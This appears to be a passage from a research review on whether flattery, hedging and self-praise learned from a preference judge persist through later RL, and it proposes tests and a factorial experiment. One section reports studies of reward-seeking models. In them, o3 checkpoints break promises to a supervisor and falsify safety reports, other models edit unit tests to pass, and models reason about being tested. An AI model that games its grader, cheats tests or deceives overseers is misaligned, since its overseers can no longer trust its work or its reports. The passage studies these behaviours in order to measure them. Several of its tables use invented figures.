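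Dropout would not remove a rubric's reward for a stock caveat. On average it scales down every criterion by the same factor, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the standard deviation. The noise that remains is greatest for answers whose advantage comes from a single criterion. Repetition in the rubric weakens this effect. If three criteria reward the same caveat and each has a 50 per cent chance of being ignored, all three are ignored in only 12.5 per cent of steps. A variant that drops similar criteria as a block raises this to 50 per cent, and it improved the reference score further. Neither version replaces the judge model, so any preference it applies across all the criteria should persist.

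### Different names and shared biases

Two judges from different developers can share the same base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models, built on either Llama or Gemma, score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", more than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

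To rule out the preference data as the cause, Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model with identical data and settings. The difference between them narrowed during the first third of training on 77,000 comparisons, then stopped narrowing. Offsetting it seemed to require about 100,000 comparisons or more. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000, and a pair that other researchers had trained with a different method still differed after more than 630,000. The original language models showed the same leanings in their word probabilities, even before instruction tuning.

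A developer who replaces one Llama-based judge with another may therefore keep some of the old judge's preferences, even if the new one was trained on different comparisons. The evidence concerns one-word answers about values, so it is still unclear whether judges inherit a bias toward length or compliments in the same way.

Choosing another base model is no guarantee of independence either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine judges were wrong on the same items and found an average correlation of 0.39. A panel of $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation $\rho$ carries about as much information as

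$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, which here is 2.2. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) arrived at 3.5 for a bank of ten judges and found that model family, prompt style and training seed did not adequately explain the shared errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), mixing families under the same prompt did not make errors independent. One source of the overlap is simple. As *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

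*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when judges underrate a whole kind of correct answer, a model trained on their scores learns to refuse questions of that kind, even though it can answer them correctly. The effect persists when a jury of judges does the scoring. If the preference judge and its replacement underrate the same kind of answer, later reinforcement learning would keep rewarding the refusals learned during preference tuning.

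### Measuring the overlap before training

Two judges' names and base models don't establish whether they reward the same habit, so a tester should measure this with pairs of answers that differ only in the habit. The tester samples answers from both the tuned model and the control, on the prompts intended for later RL, and has an editing model rewrite each answer once with the habit and once without. Both versions are rewritten because a judge may score the editing model's style higher. A person or a strong model then discards any pair whose versions differ in correctness or content, much as Zhou, Huang and colleagues did when they tested judges for bias.

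Both judges score every version, using the instructions and rubrics they have in training. If a judge compares answers side by side, it should see each pair in both orders, because even fairly accurate judges can change their verdict when the order changes. The premium of judge $J$ over $n$ pairs is

$$\delta_J=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s_J(x_i,y_i^{+})-s_J(x_i,y_i^{-})}{\sigma_J}$$

Here $y_i^{+}$ has the habit, $y_i^{-}$ lacks it, and $\sigma_J$ is the typical standard deviation of the judge's scores for ordinary answers to the same prompt. Dividing by $\sigma_J$ makes scores from judges with different scales comparable, and GRPO scales the reward in the same way. If the standardised differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, 400 pairs give a 95 per cent margin of error of about ±0.05.

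If both judges' premiums are positive, the new judge will go on rewarding the habit. If the new premium is near zero, the new judge won't actively remove the habit. The tester should compare premiums separately for each kind of prompt, because two judges can have the same average premium even if one rewards compliments on poems and the other rewards them in medical advice. The tester also needs to test habits that the first judge didn't obviously reward, since the new judge may reward one of those.

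The premium alone doesn't predict what training will do, because the model also has to show the habit often enough for the judge to reward it, as Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure implies. A further check, based on CHERRL's odds ratios, is whether the habit accompanies good or poor work in the model's own answers. For each prompt, the tester can compare the judge's average score for naturally occurring answers with and without the habit. If that difference is much larger than the premium from the edited pairs, part of it comes from the habit appearing more often in better answers.

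### One invented model and three possible judges

The following numbers are invented. After preference tuning, a model compliments the user in 30 per cent of its answers and praises its own work in 5 per cent. For a matched control, the figures are 12 and 2 per cent. Later RL will have no KL penalty, and the developer can choose between three judges for it. The overlap test has measured the judges' premiums.

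The simplified equation for such training has a solution that makes the outcomes easy to calculate. With

$$F(p)=2\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1}{1-p}-\frac{1}{p}$$

a habit moves from its starting rate to the rate at which $F(p_{\text{after}})=F(p_{\text{before}})+k\delta$, where $k$ depends on the length of the run. Here $k=100$, and the two habits change independently.

| Judge | Premium for compliments | Premium for self-praise | Compliments, tuned and control | Self-praise, tuned and control | Outcome |
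|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.05 | 0 | 59% and 21% | 5% and 2% | Amplified |
| B | −0.5 | 0 | 2.1% and 1.8% | 5% and 2% | Extinguished |
| C | −0.5 | +0.2 | 2.1% and 1.8% | 25% and 3% | Redirected |

Like the first judge, Judge A rewards compliments, though only slightly. The gap between the models grows from 1.1 to 1.7 in log-odds because the tuned model writes more compliments for the judge to reward. Judge B penalises compliments ten times as strongly as A rewards them, and the gap falls to 0.1. With a milder penalty (a premium of −0.05), the compliment rates would end at 16 and 8 per cent, and about two-thirds of the gap would remain.

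Training with Judge C removes the compliments just as well, but this judge rewards self-praise. The tuned model's self-praise increases far more than the control's, and the gap between them grows from 0.9 to 2.3. The wider gap depends on the tuned model's slightly higher starting rate. If both models had started at 2 per cent, both would have finished at 3 per cent, and the new judge would have produced no redirection in a run of this length.

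With an ideal KL penalty, measured from each model's own starting point, the gap in compliments would instead stay at 1.1 under all three judges. Interpreting the overlap test therefore requires knowing the training settings. The test also has to cover more than the habit that prompted the change of judge, because a tester who counted only compliments would record the same success for B and C.

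## Telling a fixed habit from a model of the judge

In the example with Judges A, B and C, a habit changes only as training reinforces or weakens it. A model could instead have learned to work out what its grader rewards and write that. As long as the grader likes compliments, such a model may flatter as often as one with a fixed complimentary style, and counting compliments won't tell them apart until the judge changes.

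*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, where the grader can be a reward model, a test or a monitor. A belief here is just information the model has absorbed that can affect its answers. Reward-seeking varies in degree and can depend on context, so a model might do it in coding tasks but not in conversation.

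### Predictions for a change of judge

Let the log-odds of a compliment be

$$L=s+g\,b$$

where $s$ is the model's fixed style and $b$ is its belief about the grader: +1 if the grader rewards compliments, 0 if it ignores them and −1 if it penalises them. The weight $g$ is how strongly the model acts on that belief. Two invented models both compliment the user in 60 per cent of answers under the old judge:

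| Model | Old judge rewards compliments | New judge ignores them | New judge penalises them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed style ($s=0.4$, $g=0$) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Follows the judge ($s=-1.1$, $g=1.5$) | 60% | 25% | 7% |

The last two columns give the rates just after each model learns about the new judge, before any training on that judge's scores. The fixed-style model needs that training to change. In the simplified equation for RL without a KL penalty, a premium of −0.2 would leave its rate at 16 per cent halfway through a run as long as the one in the three-judge example, and the rate would reach 7 per cent only at the end.

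The clearest test uses a judge that ignores compliments, because its scores neither reward nor penalize a fixed habit of giving them. The model also has to learn about the new judge from something other than reward. Otherwise, a model that adapts to the judge would need some training too, and the rate of compliments may fall gradually in both models.

Preference tuning could raise either $s$ or $g$. If it raised $g$, flattery might show almost no carryover after a change of judge, but the tuned model would still be quicker to adopt whatever the next judge rewards. It could then take up self-praise faster than its control, even if the two models began with equal rates of it. This would be redirection without the head start that produced it under Judge C.

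### Training copies on opposite beliefs

The easiest way to tell a model about a new judge is to describe the judge in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues tried this and found it unreliable. OpenAI's gpt-5.5 sometimes thought the description was a test and deliberately wrote code in the style that users were said to prefer. It followed the judge clearly when the description was in the developer's instructions, but only weakly when it was in the user's message.

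The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore used training to give the model the information. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, from a fictional world in which the grader rewards a particular style of code. The model under study then trained on these documents by predicting each next token, as in pretraining. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed a model acting on that information, because the model under study could then have simply copied the behaviour.

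Teaching one belief is not enough, because a model that learns the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, may conclude that users like them too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about a fictional EU law requiring comprehensions and reasoned that the leadership must want it to comply. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, adds that the documents might simply make comprehensions more salient.

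The final method therefore sets the grader against another authority, which can be users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, the fictional EU law. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want ordinary loops. Another copy learns the reverse. Both then do the same coding tasks, and the experimenters compare how often they use comprehensions:

$$\Delta=L(p_{\text{grader for, users against}})-L(p_{\text{grader against, users for}})$$

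Let $d$ be the weight the model gives to users' wishes. The log-odds for the two copies are $s+g-d$ and $s-g+d$, so

$$\Delta=2(g-d)$$

The fixed style $s$ cancels out. A model that uses comprehensions 90 per cent of the time and one that uses them 10 per cent of the time both have a gap of zero if the documents don't affect their choice. A positive gap means the grader has more influence than users do. On its own, a growing gap could mean either that $g$ has risen or that $d$ has fallen.

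To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the authority it had learned to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's tendency to favour the grader. The method is therefore more reliable for comparing a model before and after training than for determining which authority it favours overall.

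### Broken promises and edited tests

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to checkpoints from the capabilities-focused RL run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one test, the model can finish a coding task only with a restricted editing tool. To get access to the tool, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use it. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse.

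| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87 per cent of the time before it received any documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore changed little, and nearly all of the gap came from the copy that learned the grader rewards honesty. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its original level. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made both copies more honest, so the gap between the copies is better evidence than either rate alone. A second test, in which the model can falsify safety reports, also produced a small gap early in RL and a large one late.

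The coding-style results help to separate $g$ from $d$. Across four checkpoints and 14 sets of tasks, the grader's average lead over each of the three other authorities grew. If the model had only started giving users less weight, the gap between users and the EU law would have shrunk, but the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The grader's lead grew most clearly on short Python tasks and in the promise test, while results were mixed on longer programming exercises and on tasks involving an ethical dilemma.

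The late checkpoint also mentioned the documents more often in its reasoning, so part of the growth may reflect better recall during the tasks. When Højmark and colleagues counted only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap still grew. But on ten of the 14 sets of tasks, this filter kept at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's answers, which may not be typical of the rest. The evidence also comes from a single RL run.

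Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models using RL with rewards from unit tests, and the models learned to pass by editing the tests. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points on short Python tasks. In Kimi K2.5, which seemed to have learned the cheating less thoroughly, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents were about coding style and never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned more than how to edit tests. The training also used no AI judge, so replacing the preference judge with a verifier won't necessarily stop a model from learning to follow graders.

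### Which training came before the rise

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied the reasoning that o3 wrote during the same RL run. They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario, such as tests the model suspects will run after it submits its answer. On alignment tests, the share of answers that mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. That share stayed at zero on hard engineering tasks, but metagaming in the broader sense increased there too. It also increased in tests where the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

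The run took place before any safety or alignment training, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't specify whether SFT or preference tuning for general helpfulness preceded it. All of its checkpoints share the same earlier training, so the increase must have happened during RL, although earlier training could have supplied the first examples for RL to reinforce. The run therefore suggests that this kind of reasoning can grow without preference tuning for safety, but it doesn't rule out a role for other preference tuning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also report, in a footnote to the version OpenAI published, a similar increase when safety-trained models received more capabilities training, though they haven't studied it in depth.

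The order of Olmo 3's training stages is known. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark to Olmo 3 checkpoints from each stage and sampled three answers to each prompt. They used GPT-5.4 to check each answer for any sign that the model took the prompt for a test.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final Think model |
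|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

Most of these signs of test recognition were weak or ambiguous. SFT raised their rate in both models, while DPO lowered it slightly in one and left it about the same in the other. The clearest later rise came in the larger model, after the DPO stage, so preference tuning doesn't seem to be the main source of test recognition in Olmo 3. Recognising a test is necessary for reward-seeking but not sufficient, since a model can notice that someone is grading it and still answer as it otherwise would.

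### How reward could select for following the judge

On the behavioural selection account, reasoning about the grader is one more pattern that RL can reinforce. If attempts that contain such reasoning earn more reward on average than attempts without it, the reasoning becomes more common, whether or not the developer wanted it. But its advantage may not last, because the model is also getting better at the task itself.

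Suppose a model reasons about the grader in 0.1 per cent of attempts, and this reasoning raises the average reward by 0.1. By the earlier rule for rare habits in training without a KL penalty, the reasoning becomes common after about 5,000 steps. If the model masters the task in 1,000 steps and then gains nothing more from thinking about the grader, the reasoning stays rare. Now suppose training rotates through 100 kinds of task, each of which takes 1,000 steps of practice to master. If skill at one task doesn't help with the others but reasoning about graders helps with all of them, every step reinforces that reasoning. It still becomes common after about 5,000 steps, when the model has had only 50 steps on each task. Real skills do transfer between tasks, so the difference would be smaller in practice, but on this account varied training should favour reward-seeking.

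Varied judges should have a similar effect. Suppose one judge adds 0.1 to the score for a compliment, another subtracts 0.1, and each scores half the prompts. Giving compliments at a fixed rate then leaves the average score unchanged. A model that can tell from the prompt which judge will score its answer, and gives compliments only when that judge rewards them, raises its average score by 0.05. If a single judge scored compliments the same way on every prompt, a fixed habit would score as well as following the judge. Mixing judges with opposite preferences may therefore prevent a fixed habit and encourage judge-following instead. It could also just teach the model to use compliments on some kinds of prompt, which would look the same until a new judge scored those prompts.

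On this account, the usual form of preference tuning is more likely to produce a fixed style. DPO trains on finished answers, which seldom mention the judge that compared them, while RL can reinforce whatever reasoning the model writes before a rewarded answer. The results for o3 and the models that cheated on tests are consistent with this. But nobody measured how often those models reasoned about graders before RL, or how much that reasoning increased their reward, so the results don't test the account directly.

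### Unreliable reasoning and altered models

A model's written reasoning may not be what drives its behaviour. In a test where o3 reports its own survey answers to a safety board, reasoning about oversight increased during RL, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started. Heidari and colleagues found a similar mismatch between models' internal activations and their written answers. In each of the six models they studied, a direction in the activations separated test prompts from ordinary ones, but a prompt's position along that direction hardly predicted whether the answer would mention a test, with rank correlations below 0.19. Pushing the activations along the direction did make such mentions more common, so the two are at least somewhat related.

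A lack of such reasoning is just as hard to interpret. In the test with falsified reports, metagaming fell from 54.9 per cent of answers at the end of the RL run to 2.7 per cent in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning about oversight or only stopped writing it down. The contrastive method avoids this problem because it compares what the copies do.

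However, training on the documents can change the disposition the method is meant to measure. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority. The models took their own authority's side in 67 to 72 per cent of cases before they saw the documents and in 37 to 46 per cent afterwards, though each still favoured its own authority over the others. If the documents weaken a tuned model's disposition more than the control model's, the comparison will understate the effect of preference tuning.

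A gap near zero may also mean that the model didn't use the documents. In the promise test, Kimi K2.5 mentioned the relevant preferences in only about 1 per cent of its reasoning about one coding style, and hardly ever adopted that style, regardless of which authority wanted it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training settings many times to get reliable results, and warn that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

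### Documents about length, hedging and flattery

To adapt the method to flattery, a tester would train two copies each of the preference-tuned model and its matched control. One copy of each model would learn that the grader rewards compliments and users dislike them, and the other would learn the reverse. The invented results below include two tuned models that would look identical if the tester had taught only the first belief.

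| Model | Compliments, grader for and users against | Compliments, grader against and users for | Average log-odds | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25% | 22% | −1.2 | 0.2 |
| Tuned, fixed style | 60% | 56% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Tuned, follows the judge | 60% | 6% | −1.2 | 3.2 |

In the simple model above, the average of the two log-odds is the fixed style $s$, because $g$ and $d$ cancel, and the gap between them is $2(g-d)$. Preference tuning has therefore left the fixed-style model with log-odds of a compliment 1.5 higher than the control's, and no extra tendency to follow the grader. In the judge-following model, it has left the style unchanged and widened the gap by 3.

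The gaps of 0.2 are not reliably different from zero. When Højmark and colleagues trained the same copy five times, with slightly different samples of documents, the rate of comprehensions ranged from 82 to 86 per cent, a spread of about 0.3 in log-odds. The five samples shared most of their documents, so the rate would probably vary more across independent samples. A tester therefore needs several copies for each belief as well as many answers from each copy.

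These documents need more care than those about code. A model trained to predict a document's text learns its style as well as its claims, so a memo that praises caution in heavily hedged prose could teach hedging by imitation. The two sets of documents should match in length, warmth and number of caveats, whatever they claim about the grader. Some claims will also be harder to instil, because a model has probably seen plenty of text suggesting that people enjoy compliments and little about whether programmers prefer list comprehensions. The tester should ask every copy what the grader rewards and what users want, and check that the tuned model and the control recall the claims equally well.

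The length gap is the difference in average log length between the two copies' final answers. For hedging, the documents should state that the grader rewards caveats whether or not the answer is correct. A model that hedges to please the grader should then add caveats even to answers it gets right.

Testing a neutral feature, such as bullet points instead of paragraphs, helps to show how general the tendency is. If preference tuning widens the gap for bullet points as well as for compliments, it has probably made the model more responsive to graders in general. The prompts should include conversations like those in later RL and others with no sign of grading. Højmark and colleagues chose coding because tests make the grader conspicuous, so a model that follows the grader in code may not do so when a user asks for feedback on a poem.

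## An experiment that could settle the question

None of the studies described so far varies both the judge used in preference tuning and the source of the later reward. A factorial design would vary both by pairing every judge with every reward source.

Three versions of preference tuning start from the same SFT checkpoint and use the same prompts and pairs of answers. Only the labels differ. Judge A picks the preferred answer in one version, judge B picks it in another, and a coin toss picks it in the control. Running each version with five random seeds gives 15 models. Copies of each model then go through four conditions: no further training, RL with a verifier, RL with judge A, and RL with judge B. Three of these conditions involve training, so the experiment takes 45 RL runs and ends with 60 models to test.

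Judge B's labels also make up for a weakness in the control. Coin-toss labels give DPO nothing consistent to learn, so the control models stay closer to the SFT checkpoint than the judge-labelled models. If the two groups later behave differently, the cause could be how far preference tuning moved the models rather than what it taught them. Models tuned on A's labels and models tuned on B's labels have both learned from consistent choices, so distance from the checkpoint is less likely to explain a difference between them.

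### Judges, answers and prompts

The two judges have to disagree about the habit. The overlap test with edited pairs can establish this before any training, for example by showing that judge A raises scores for compliments and judge B lowers them. If no two available judges differ enough, the experimenter can make two versions of one judge and give each a different bonus, much as Wang and colleagues did in CHERRL. The result would then be weaker evidence about real judges, but the experimenter would know what each version rewarded.

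One model, preferably the SFT model itself, should write both answers in every pair. Otherwise a judge could favour a particular teacher, and the student could pick up that teacher's habits, which Blank and colleagues showed can happen even without a judge. The SFT checkpoint must not have had preference tuning already, which rules out most released instruct models. Lu and colleagues used 60,000 pairs and $\beta=0.1$ on models with 1 billion parameters, which is a guide to how much data to use.

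The RL prompts are harder to choose, because the same ones have to suit a verifier and both judges. Lyu and colleagues trained on maths problems with the judge as the only reward, and separately marked the same answers with a rule-based checker. The checker agreed with a blind hand audit on 195 of 200 answers. But a maths problem on its own is unlikely to prompt flattery. A better prompt includes the user's own attempt, such as "I multiplied 17 by 24 and got 398. Where did I go wrong?" A program can check whether the reply arrives at 408, and the model can still praise the attempt, add caveats or recommend its own explanation.

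Everything else in RL should be identical across the 45 runs, including the prompts and their order, the number of steps, the learning rate and the cap on answer length. Lyu and colleagues' settings of 32 prompts per step, eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty are a reasonable start. Six hundred steps would be safer than their 300, because in CHERRL the model began to exploit a bonus for self-praise only at steps 460 and 478. Their cap of 1,536 tokens suits short maths answers, but an experiment that measures length needs a cap several times the average answer length.

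Even if every run uses the same KL penalty, it can be measured from each model's own starting point, which tends to preserve the gap between models, or from the shared SFT checkpoint, which tends to close it. Leaving the penalty out avoids biasing the experiment toward either result. The findings would then apply only to runs without a penalty, but a few repeats with one could test whether they still hold.

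The experiment would take a moderate amount of compute with a small model. Lyu and colleagues' main runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 4.8 hours each on one GPU. At that rate, 45 runs would take 216 GPU hours, or about 430 with 600 steps, excluding the preference tuning and the tests. Using a 7-billion-parameter model or a large judge would take several times as much compute.

### What to measure

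The tester should measure compliments, self-praise, hedging, capitulation and the length of the final answer in all 60 models, using two sets of prompts. One set would resemble the RL prompts, and the other would cover different tasks, perhaps giving medical advice or feedback on a poem.

Effects on the unlike prompts will probably be smaller. In experiments with survey opinions, Liu and colleagues found that training shifted a model's answers less on questions outside the training data, and that the shift levelled off once more than about 70 per cent of the training data favoured one side. Between 8 and 19 per cent of answers to those questions matched neither group, while on covered questions the share was at most 2.5 per cent in all but one case. Testers who drop unclear answers should therefore report how many they dropped in each condition.

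A keyword rule or a separate classifier can count the habits, but neither judge used in training should. The main comparison is worth running with two detectors. When Lu and colleagues checked their keyword test for refusals against a trained classifier, the two methods gave the same result for 97 to 99 per cent of answers, and the average difference between their models was 9.3 points with one and 8.2 with the other.

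The hidden checker measures task accuracy in every run, including those where a judge supplies the reward. A reference judge scores overall quality. To keep it independent, the experimenter shouldn't use it to label pairs, write rubrics or pick the best checkpoint. The experimenter should also run all these tests at intervals during RL, because a wide gap halfway through can disappear by the end.

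### One contrast for each outcome

Let $L_{ij}$ be the average log-odds of a habit over the five seeds, for earlier labels $i$ and later condition $j$. The index $S$ stands for shuffled labels and 0 for no later RL. For a habit that judge A rewarded, the gap before later RL, the carryover after it and the change between them are

$$G=L_{A0}-L_{S0},\qquad C_j=L_{Aj}-L_{Sj},\qquad I_j=C_j-G$$

Any of the four outcomes requires a clear gap at the start. Given that gap, later RL has amplified the habit if $I_j$ is positive, kept it if $I_j$ is near zero, and extinguished it if $C_j$ is near zero. It has redirected the habit if $I_j$ is negative for that habit and positive for another that the new reward favours. For a habit that judge B rewarded, the formulas use $B$ in place of $A$.

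In the invented results below, judge A rewards compliments and penalizes needless caveats. Judge B does the opposite and also rewards self-praise. None of the three affects the verifier's score.

| Habit | Earlier labels | No later RL | Verifier | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliments | Judge A | 30% | 31% | 64% | 2.1% |
| Compliments | Shuffled | 8% | 8% | 13% | 1.7% |
| Self-praise | Judge A | 6% | 6% | 6% | 43% |
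| Self-praise | Shuffled | 3% | 3% | 3% | 7% |
| Needless caveats | Judge B | 40% | 39% | 2.2% | 73% |
| Needless caveats | Shuffled | 15% | 15% | 1.9% | 33% |

Five comparisons from this table cover the four outcomes:

| Habit and later reward | Gap before | Carryover | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliments, verifier | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 | Kept |
| Compliments, judge A | 1.6 | 2.5 | +0.9 | Amplified |
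| Caveats, judge A | 1.3 | 0.1 | −1.2 | Extinguished |
| Compliments, judge B | 1.6 | 0.2 | −1.4 | Redirected |
| Self-praise, judge B | 0.7 | 2.3 | +1.6 | Redirected |

The caveat habit counts as extinguished only if the models that stopped adding caveats did not start giving compliments, or doing anything else judge A rewards, more than the controls did.

The design can also show whether it matters that the same judge returns. The contrast

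$$M=(L_{AA}-L_{BA})-(L_{AB}-L_{BB})$$

takes the gap between models tuned on A's labels and models tuned on B's, and asks how much wider it is after RL with judge A than after RL with judge B. Suppose the models tuned on B's labels complimented users in 5 per cent of answers after judge A and 1.4 per cent after judge B. With the rates above, $M$ would be 3.1. This contrast doesn't use the shuffled models, so it avoids their weakness as a control.

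### How small an effect the design can detect

If the results of separate runs in one cell have a standard deviation of $s$, and each cell has $n$ seeds, the standard error of a contrast between four independent cells is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{4s^2}{n}}=\frac{2s}{\sqrt n}$$

With $s=0.25$ in log-odds and five seeds, the standard error is 0.22. A real change of 0.6 has about a three-in-four chance of reaching statistical significance, and a change of 0.3 has about a one-in-four chance. The design therefore can't reliably detect changes smaller than about 0.6.

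That limit matters because the simplified equation predicts an effect of about that size. In the earlier example without a KL penalty, a favourable reward widened the gap from 1.5 to 2.1. The experiment would need 22 seeds and 198 RL runs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of 0.3. *What Broke & Why* gives similar figures for a simple comparison of two methods. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points across runs, confirming a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, and confirming a 2-point gain takes about 99.

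The same limit applies to a finding that RL kept a habit. If the estimated change is zero, the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −0.45 to +0.45. If the original gap was 1.6, the tester could conclude that at least 70 per cent of it survived, but not that all of it did. If the gap was only 0.5, the result would be compatible with almost any outcome.

The assumed 0.25 is a guess with some support. Liu and colleagues repeated their training with three seeds. After SFT and GRPO, the share of answers on one side had a standard deviation of 0.064 in two of three models, or about 0.26 in log-odds for a share near one half. With DPO between the two stages, as in this design, the standard deviation was 0.033 to 0.037 in all three models, or about 0.14 in log-odds. Flattery may vary more than multiple-choice opinions, so a pilot with three or four runs should come first. The pilot needs to measure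 the spread between independent runs, not the variation between prompts or neighbouring training steps.

Using the same seeds for every version of the labels may reduce the error in comparing them. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) ran two RL algorithms on the same three seeds, and with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, one beat the other by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.17, compared with the 0.76 expected from the spread of each algorithm's scores if the runs were unrelated. The results of Lu and colleagues are less consistent. When the RL task was finding common divisors, pairing runs by seed cut the standard deviation of the difference in lost refusals from about 4.3 points to 1.0. On another arithmetic task, it was 3.4 with pairing, slightly above the 2.9 expected without it. These figures are all imprecise because each comes from only three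 seeds. It makes sense to pair the runs but to plan the experiment as though pairing won't reduce the error.

Adding test questions can't make up for having too few training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with different seeds and found that variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the sampling error that papers usually report. With 1,000 answers, the sampling error in log-odds is 0.07 for a compliment rate of 30 per cent and 0.23 for a rate of 2 per cent. The second figure is almost as large as the assumed spread between runs, so it is worth collecting 5,000 answers from each model when measuring rare habits.

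It would also help to repeat one RL condition a few times from a single starting model, to see how much of the variation between runs arises during RL. *WinDOM* (2026), a study of models that operate graphical interfaces, ran GRPO three times from the same checkpoint, and accuracies on its main test differed by at most 0.9 points. If repeats here differ almost as much as runs from different starting models, most of the variation arises during RL, and more seeds for the preference stage would add little.

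Length needs a separate calculation because it varies more between seeds than accuracy does. In *QLPO* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on three seeds had an average accuracy of 68.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and an average length of 9,256 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,076, or about 12 per cent. On a log scale, the four-cell contrast would have a standard error of about 0.10, so the experiment would reliably detect an effect only if later RL changed the ratio of the tuned model's length to the control's by about a third or more.

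Five habits, three later rewards and two sets of prompts make 30 contrasts, and one or two would look significant by chance. The experimenter should name the few contrasts that matter and record a prediction for each before training starts. Lyu and colleagues limited themselves to five main tests and corrected the results for multiple testing.

### Retraining with the old judge

When a habit seems extinguished, the model may have lost it or may only have stopped showing it. Psychologists test for this by looking for savings, where something once learned comes back faster than it would be learned anew. Here, after RL with judge B, the tester would briefly train the five models tuned on judge A's labels and their five controls with judge A, and compare how quickly they pick up the habit. *Lost but not erased* (2026) used a convenient measure of this speed in speech models that relearned a first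 language after training on another. It tested the models every 100 steps, interpolated to find when accuracy crossed a fixed threshold, and bootstrapped the confidence intervals over seeds.

A small difference at the start of retraining can look like savings. In the invented results, judge B leaves compliments in 2.1 per cent of the tuned models' answers and 1.7 per cent of the controls'. Under the simplified equation, the controls would then need 28 per cent more steps to reach 10 per cent, even if no trace of the old habit remained. A test with 1,000 answers would be too small to distinguish these rates, which correspond to 21 and 17 compliments. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) had the same problem when its models relearned facts, because the leftover difference at the start was larger than the estimated savings. The study estimated that savings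 would still be positive for facts with no leftover advantage, but it doesn't claim to have removed every difference.

The equation also suggests that brief retraining could show nothing. If a judge raises the controls' compliments from 8 to 13 per cent over a full run, raising them from 2.1 to 10 per cent would take almost seven such runs, because the model now writes so few compliments for the judge to reward. To avoid this, the tester can add a fixed bonus for compliments to judge A's score, or fine-tune both groups on a few flattering answers. In the same simplified setting, such fine-tuning raises the log-odds of a rare habit at nearly the same speed whatever its exact rate, so a slightly higher starting rate matters much less than it does with a judge's rewards.

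The answer also depends on when retraining starts. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks trained on an artificial grammar, then on a version with some rules deleted, then on the original again. They relearned most of the deleted rules much faster than new networks learned them, but this advantage disappeared after long fine-tuning. The lowest level of rules took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, because the network first had to undo their suppression. Retraining should therefore start from several checkpoints of the run with judge B, since a habit may leave a trace that speeds relearning at step 200 but is gone by step 600.

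Liu and colleagues' experiments with opinion models give some support to the same conclusion. Besides the Llama experiments described earlier, they fine-tuned Qwen3 and OLMo 2 models towards the side each one currently opposed. Where later training had changed a clear first preference, 55 and 64 per cent of the relevant answers switched, compared with 20 and 26 per cent where it had left the preference in place. However, some of the changed models had only become neutral, so the fine-tuning didn't always push them back towards their original preference.

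### Changing the judge halfway

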